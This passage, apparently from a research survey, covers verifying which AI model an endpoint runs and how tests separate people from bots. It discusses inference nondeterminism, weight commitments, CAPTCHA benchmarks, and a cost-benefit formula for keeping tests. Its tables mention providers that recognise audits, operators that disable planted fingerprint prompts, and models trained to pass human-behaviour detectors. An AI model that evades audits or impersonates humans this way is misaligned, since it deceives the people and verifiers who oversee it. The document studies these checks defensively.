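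One cause is rounding. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order of addition in a language model can depend on how many requests the server is handling, as well as on the chip and software. If two candidates for the next token are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then change too.

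*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a comparison of one model setting across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and answer length varied by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models' outputs diverged on almost every problem within about the first 100 tokens, so a simple text comparison would constantly flag honest providers wrongly.

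Developers can make the results repeatable by fixing the order of the arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab did this for a single type of chip, which made the main calculations about 20% slower. The 2026 work aims for identical results on different types of GPU, which would let an auditor use different hardware from the provider's. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that this is hard because manufacturers do not fully document how their chips round and add numbers.

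Some checking services depend on this repeatability. In *EigenAI* (2026), a company describes its own system, in which independent parties rerun a model and compare the outputs. A difference of even one bit would make honest disagreement indistinguishable from cheating. *DiFR* predicts that checks across different providers will have to allow for harmless variation. A generous allowance avoids false accusations but also lets through slightly altered models, and mild compression may change a model by about that much.

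Rerunning a model is most practical for open models, or for an auditor whom the developer trusts with a closed one. Song notes that an ordinary customer of a closed model cannot see the weights, the full text the model received, or the random choices the provider's software made.

### Linking the weights to a name

All these methods tie an answer to particular weights, but none can show which model name belongs to those weights. In *NanoZK* (2026), the verifier must check the commitment "against the announced model identity" before accepting a proof. So someone the verifier trusts must publish a list linking model names to commitments or hashes.

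For an open model, anyone can check which model a commitment belongs to. Sable uses a fixed program to convert the public weights, so a customer can download them, repeat the conversion and calculate the commitment. For a closed model, the developer has to publish the commitment. Publishing it would expose a reseller who sold a small open model as GPT-5, because the reseller could not produce a proof that matched OpenAI's commitment.

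A proof of computation is less useful when the developer is the one under suspicion. A company could commit to a weak model from the start, give it an impressive name and provide a valid proof for every answer. Gong and colleagues show that a valid proof does not establish that the model used as much computation as its advertised size suggests. The proof can still show that the company has not changed the weights since it published the commitment.

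*AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful, since users could find out whether it is the version that outside evaluators tested. The evaluators would record the commitment alongside their safety results. If the developer later retrained the model, the commitment would change, showing that the old results no longer applied.

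*Attestable Audit* links the hash to a measured property instead of a name. A testing program with access to the secret weights runs on a protected machine, and the resulting certificate might give the model's score for resisting malicious instructions hidden in a prompt. The customer learns how the weights performed without trusting the name, though how much they learn depends on the test.

A hash of the weights also leaves out the prompts and settings a model runs with, so it would not have exposed the resold Gemini endpoints that ran the right model but apparently cut its reasoning. Song's commitment therefore also covers hidden prompts, the number format and the rules for choosing tokens. Each permitted combination needs its own published value, as does every update or compressed version sold under the same name.

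Constantin reports that regulators could use such proofs to check that a company's chips are serving only approved models. The regulators would first have to decide which commitments to approve, and test the models behind them.

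## How the tests differ and when each is expected to fail

Better generative models are weakening identity tests that rely on ability, such as CAPTCHA puzzles and physical tasks on video calls. They are not weakening tests that rely on a private key, although people can still steal, sell or lend keys. Researchers and companies have often predicted that tests only people can pass will disappear, but they have rarely said when.

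### Nine cases compared

The last column gives the main weakness that would remain if AI stopped improving today.

| Case | Claim tested | Difference relied on | Effect of better generative models | Main weakness unrelated to AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA puzzles and background scoring | The visitor is human | People solve puzzles and use web pages in ways that programs cannot | Shrinks it | Paid human solvers |
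| Challenges during calls | The caller is a particular person | A real face or voice can do things that a live fake cannot | Shrinks it for some tasks | A real person whom an impostor coaches |
| Selfie liveness checks | A living person who matches the document is present | Living faces differ from photos, masks and generated video | Shrinks it mainly for generated video | A forged document with the impostor's own photo |
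| Proof of personhood | The account belongs to one unique person | Each person has one body, and later holds a private key | Little effect on keys, more on puzzle-based enrolment | Sold and rented credentials |
| Agent-only tests | The visitor is an AI agent | Agents read and answer faster than people | Widens it | A person whose agent takes the test |
| Audits of AI models | The endpoint runs the advertised model | Each model has its own pattern of answers | Unclear | A provider that recognises the audit |
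| Planted prompts | The service runs the owner's model or a descendant | Only the owner's model has learned the secret answers | No clear effect | An operator that learns the prompts or alters the answers |
| Signed web requests | The request comes from the holder of a listed key | Only the operator has the private key | None on forgery | Stolen keys and careless registration |
| Attested hardware and proofs | Particular weights produced the answer | A key in a chip, or a proof tied to the weights | None on forgery | Physical attacks on chips, or a wrong link between weights and name |

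Four of the nine cases are weak mainly because a genuine claimant can help the impostor. The helper may be a paid human solver, for example, or a coached caller with the right face. A harder challenge does not solve this, because the helper can answer it honestly.

### Four kinds of difference

These tests tell genuine claimants from impostors by their ability, speed, statistical habits or possession of a secret. Some tests combine two of these. World ID checks a person's body once and their key from then on.

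The gap in ability between people and models is shrinking, though unevenly. The latest evidence on puzzles is *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a set of 125 interactive puzzles about three-dimensional scenes, such as moving a sofa around a corner. People solved 94.1% of them and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%. The researchers analysed 380 failures by the three strongest models. None came from a misplaced click or drag, a common error in 2025, and most came from misreading the picture, especially its depth.

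As AI improves, the way a claimant solves a task may still distinguish people from programs after the answer no longer does. Rmus and colleagues tested this on the 13 tasks where people and AI agents had scored about equally. Software given only the scores had an average AUC of 55%, close to guessing. Software given data on how the people and agents had worked, including the order of their clicks, reached 88%.

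The researchers then trained models to reproduce human behaviour on three decision tasks. When they trained a model to match the features that the software measured, the software classified 66% of the model's sessions as human, compared with at most 20% for ordinary agents. The rate fell to 39% when the software used features left out of the training, and to 20% when the model attempted a different task. A verifier can therefore expect this kind of check to stay effective for longer if impostors do not know what it measures. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company with a commercial interest in the result. Their volunteers came from a single online panel, so the study provides little evidence about people who use a switch or a screen reader.

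The difference in speed is probably growing, as Xu and colleagues expect. The TuringSpace results suggest that better models don't need to reason for longer. GPT-6 Astra averaged 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 averaged 24,015 and solved fewer than half as many puzzles, although it ran at a higher reasoning setting. There is still little direct evidence on agent-only tests.

It is unclear whether tests based on statistical habits will become more or less reliable as AI improves. Auditors can still tell the newest models apart, but a provider could train a cheap model to copy the habits they measure. Most published audits compare models available at about the same time, so they do not show how reliability changes as models improve.

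There is no sign that better imitation is weakening tests based on a private key. Whether planted prompts keep working depends more on what the suspect service does with its copy of the model than on how well AI models imitate one another.

### Forecasts and their record

The oldest expectation, reported by von Ahn and colleagues in 2003, is that every hard AI problem would eventually be solved. It has held up for recognizing distorted text and everyday objects, but it could hardly have failed because it had no deadline.

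Recent statements are more definite. Ng Chong, head of information technology at United Nations University, built a tool in 2026 that could sometimes get past both reCAPTCHA v2's background check and its image grid. He argues in Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* that once ordinary tools on a laptop can do this, the premise that some tasks are possible only for people "stops holding". United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI* makes a similar case, but it comes from the same institution, so it is not an independent forecast. Communications of the ACM also describes AI as making these puzzles obsolete, although the computer scientist Grant Ho told the magazine that the contest is "an ongoing battle".

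IT Brew reported in September 2025 that some IT professionals expected invisible checks to replace image puzzles. Ousat and colleagues' survey of popular sites suggests that this shift is well under way.

Background scoring may also stop working. BBC Science Focus' *How AI finally won its war on CAPTCHA images* predicts that AI will soon fool it, but gives no date or detailed argument. Ousat and colleagues' tests with automated visitors already support the prediction.

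Bots overtook people in web traffic earlier than Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had forecast. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) reported in June that bots accounted for 57.4% of traffic in Cloudflare's data. Prince had expected them to overtake people by early 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post, or by the end of 2027, according to the newsletter aesiris, which cites Fortune.

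That figure does not measure how many bots can pass as people. SiliconANGLE attributes all bot traffic to AI agents, but The Jerusalem Post says it includes search crawlers and other ordinary programs, many of which never try to look human. The early crossing shows that a well-informed forecaster underestimated the growth of automated traffic, but it does not show that CAPTCHAs failed earlier than expected.

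### The case that puzzles will last

Some companies and researchers expect puzzles to keep pace with models. hCaptcha describes its puzzles as "designed to adapt as frontier models improve". Nguyen suggests in *CAPTCHAs* that future versions might adapt in real time to stay ahead of automated attacks.

The best evidence for this view comes from *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), which reports that people solved nearly all of a new set of interactive puzzles while leading models passed fewer than 10% on the first attempt. Ding and colleagues point out that several of these puzzles use animation or timed clicks, which an agent working from screenshots cannot follow. Models that can watch continuous video may therefore close much of the gap without reasoning any better. Rmus and colleagues expect the same for the video tasks in their study.

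Adaptive puzzles must also stay easy for people. Andreas Plesner of ETH Zurich, whose team built a model that solved reCAPTCHA v2's image puzzles every time, told Live Science that a CAPTCHA would be of little use if solving it required a doctorate in mathematics.

However, Plesner does not consider CAPTCHAs obsolete. During the research, a network address that solved many puzzles got harder ones or was blocked. This supports the argument that puzzles can raise an attacker's costs even when a program can solve each one, though much of the protection then comes from monitoring the visitor rather than from the puzzle.

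### What the benchmark scores can support

Five studies of interactive CAPTCHAs each used different puzzles, so their scores do not form a single trend. In order of publication, the best scores were 40% (Luo and colleagues, 2025), 59% (Wang and colleagues, 2025), below 10% (*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, 2026), 90% (Song and colleagues, 2026) and 74% (TuringSpace, 2026).

Researchers who want a hard benchmark also choose tasks that current models do poorly on. A wide gap between human and model scores on a new benchmark shows that its designers found a weakness in the models, but not how long it will last.

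A model's score can vary greatly with its reasoning setting, even on the same puzzles. On one version of the 125 TuringSpace puzzles, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 67.2% at the lowest setting to 83.2% at the highest, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's rose from 29.6% to 74.4%. The human score is also uncertain because it comes from three of the paper's authors. They had not built or reviewed the puzzles, but ordinary visitors might still do worse.

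Training can also close a gap quickly. Ding and colleagues trained a small model on 55,000 solved examples, which raised its score from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly above that of the much larger Kimi K3. They had these examples because their software generates each puzzle together with its solution. An attacker who sees only the puzzles on a live site would have to get the solutions some other way.

Retesting old puzzles on new models gives better evidence of a trend. In 2025, the best agent scored 40% on Open CaptchaWorld. Ding and colleagues later ran newer models on it, and they describe existing CAPTCHA benchmarks as "largely solved". This suggests that a published type of puzzle can lose most of its usefulness within about a year and a half. The comparison is rough because they used a larger set of puzzles and reworded two of the questions. The benchmarks support a forecast that particular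 puzzle types will be short-lived, but they don't establish a date after which no puzzle could work.

### Events that would show a test has failed

The forecasts below name events that outsiders could observe, which makes them easier to check. Each event would show that the difference a test relies on no longer exists, whether or not impostors were already getting through in other ways.

| Test | Event to look for | Evidence so far |
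|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA puzzles | Models match a broad sample of people on unfamiliar puzzles, including checks of the solving process | The best model in HLL passed 45% with process checks, but there is no comparable score for people |
| Challenges during calls | Live fakes perform physical tasks that their developers could not foresee as reliably as honest callers do | Some familiar tasks already work poorly |
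| Selfie liveness checks | Independent testers find that products accept injected AI faces about as often as genuine users | The US government has announced deepfake tests |
| Proof of personhood | An enrolment check regularly accepts invented people or the same person twice | Rented accounts undermined Idena without this happening |
| Agent-only tests | People without AI help pass within the time limit | aCAPTCHA's designers only calculated times for people |
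| Audits of AI models | A cheap model matches a better one on new audit questions but remains worse at difficult work | One audit caught all 155 substitutes that were cheaper or similarly priced |
| Planted prompts | An operator disables prompts it has never seen and keeps the service useful | Attacks bypassed ten published schemes in tests |
| Signed web requests | Someone forges a signature without the private key | No practical method is known |
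| Attested hardware and proofs | A check accepts evidence for weights that did not produce the answer | Physical attacks have broken attestation on recent chips |

For CAPTCHAs, how a model's pass rate compares with people's matters more than any fixed score. A model that passes 45% of the time has matched people if they also pass 45% of the time, which could happen if the process check rejects many people who use a phone or a keyboard. Song and colleagues would need to put people through the same checks to learn whether models match them.

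On calls, a gesture test depends on whether developers of impersonation software can foresee the gestures. Once researchers publish a list, developers can train their software on it, so the software's success on that list shows only that the list has become outdated. Rmus and colleagues found the same pattern in their trained models, which did well on familiar measurements and badly on unfamiliar tasks.

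### When a test costs more than it saves

A site can have good reason to drop a test while people still do much better than machines. A test is worth using only while the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of turning genuine visitors away:

I × s × h > G × r × c

Here I is the number of impostors, s is the share of them the test stops, and h is the harm each would have done. G is the number of genuine visitors, r is the share of them the test rejects, and c is the loss caused by each rejection.

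Suppose a shop has 100,000 visits a day, 1,000 of them from impostors who would each do $20 of harm. Every genuine visitor it turns away costs it $3 in lost profit. These invented figures give the following results:

| Situation | Impostors stopped | Genuine visitors rejected | Harm prevented | Profit lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle | 90% | 4% | $18,000 | $11,880 | $6,120 gain |
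| Same puzzle, better bots | 50% | 4% | $10,000 | $11,880 | $1,880 loss |
| Harder puzzle, better bots | 70% | 8% | $14,000 | $23,760 | $9,760 loss |

The original puzzle is no longer worth using once bots pass it about 41% of the time, even though people still pass 96% of the time. The harder puzzle catches more bots but increases the overall loss, because it also turns away more genuine visitors, who outnumber impostors by 99 to one.

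Harder puzzles already burden some groups. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026), which studies pictures made of text characters and overlapping audio as CAPTCHAs, warns that some tasks that are hard for AI are also unsuitable for young, elderly and disabled people. The shop's calculation counts only its own lost profit, not what these visitors lose when they cannot use the site.

People who pass also lose time, and others give up partway. *Bots Are Better than Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2023) quotes a study that examined participants who started a task with a CAPTCHA but did not finish it. NewsNation's *Captchas are becoming more difficult to solve, but not for AI* cites an estimate of 200 million CAPTCHAs a day. If each took 33 seconds, the average for people in TuringSpace, people would spend about 1.8 million hours a day on them.

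IDMWORKS, in an article recommending alternatives, quotes a study of reCAPTCHA v2 that concluded that CAPTCHAs offer "immense cost and no security". "No security" is too strong for a site whose attackers earn so little per attempt that even a small fee deters them, because the formula counts an impostor who doesn't try as stopped.

The break-even point also depends on how common impostors are. If they made 10,000 of the shop's 100,000 visits instead of 1,000, the original puzzle would need to stop only about 5% of them to cover its cost. Growing bot traffic could keep a test worthwhile for longer, even if it lets many bots through. But some of those bots may be shopping for real customers, and blocking them also loses sales. Osmonbekov (2026) reports growth of nearly 8,000% for AI agents on the web in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*.

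A test that often rejects genuine customers can be worth keeping at a bank but not at a shoe shop. A bank about to transfer millions of dollars can tolerate far more false rejections than the shop can, especially if a rejected customer can confirm the payment through a callback.
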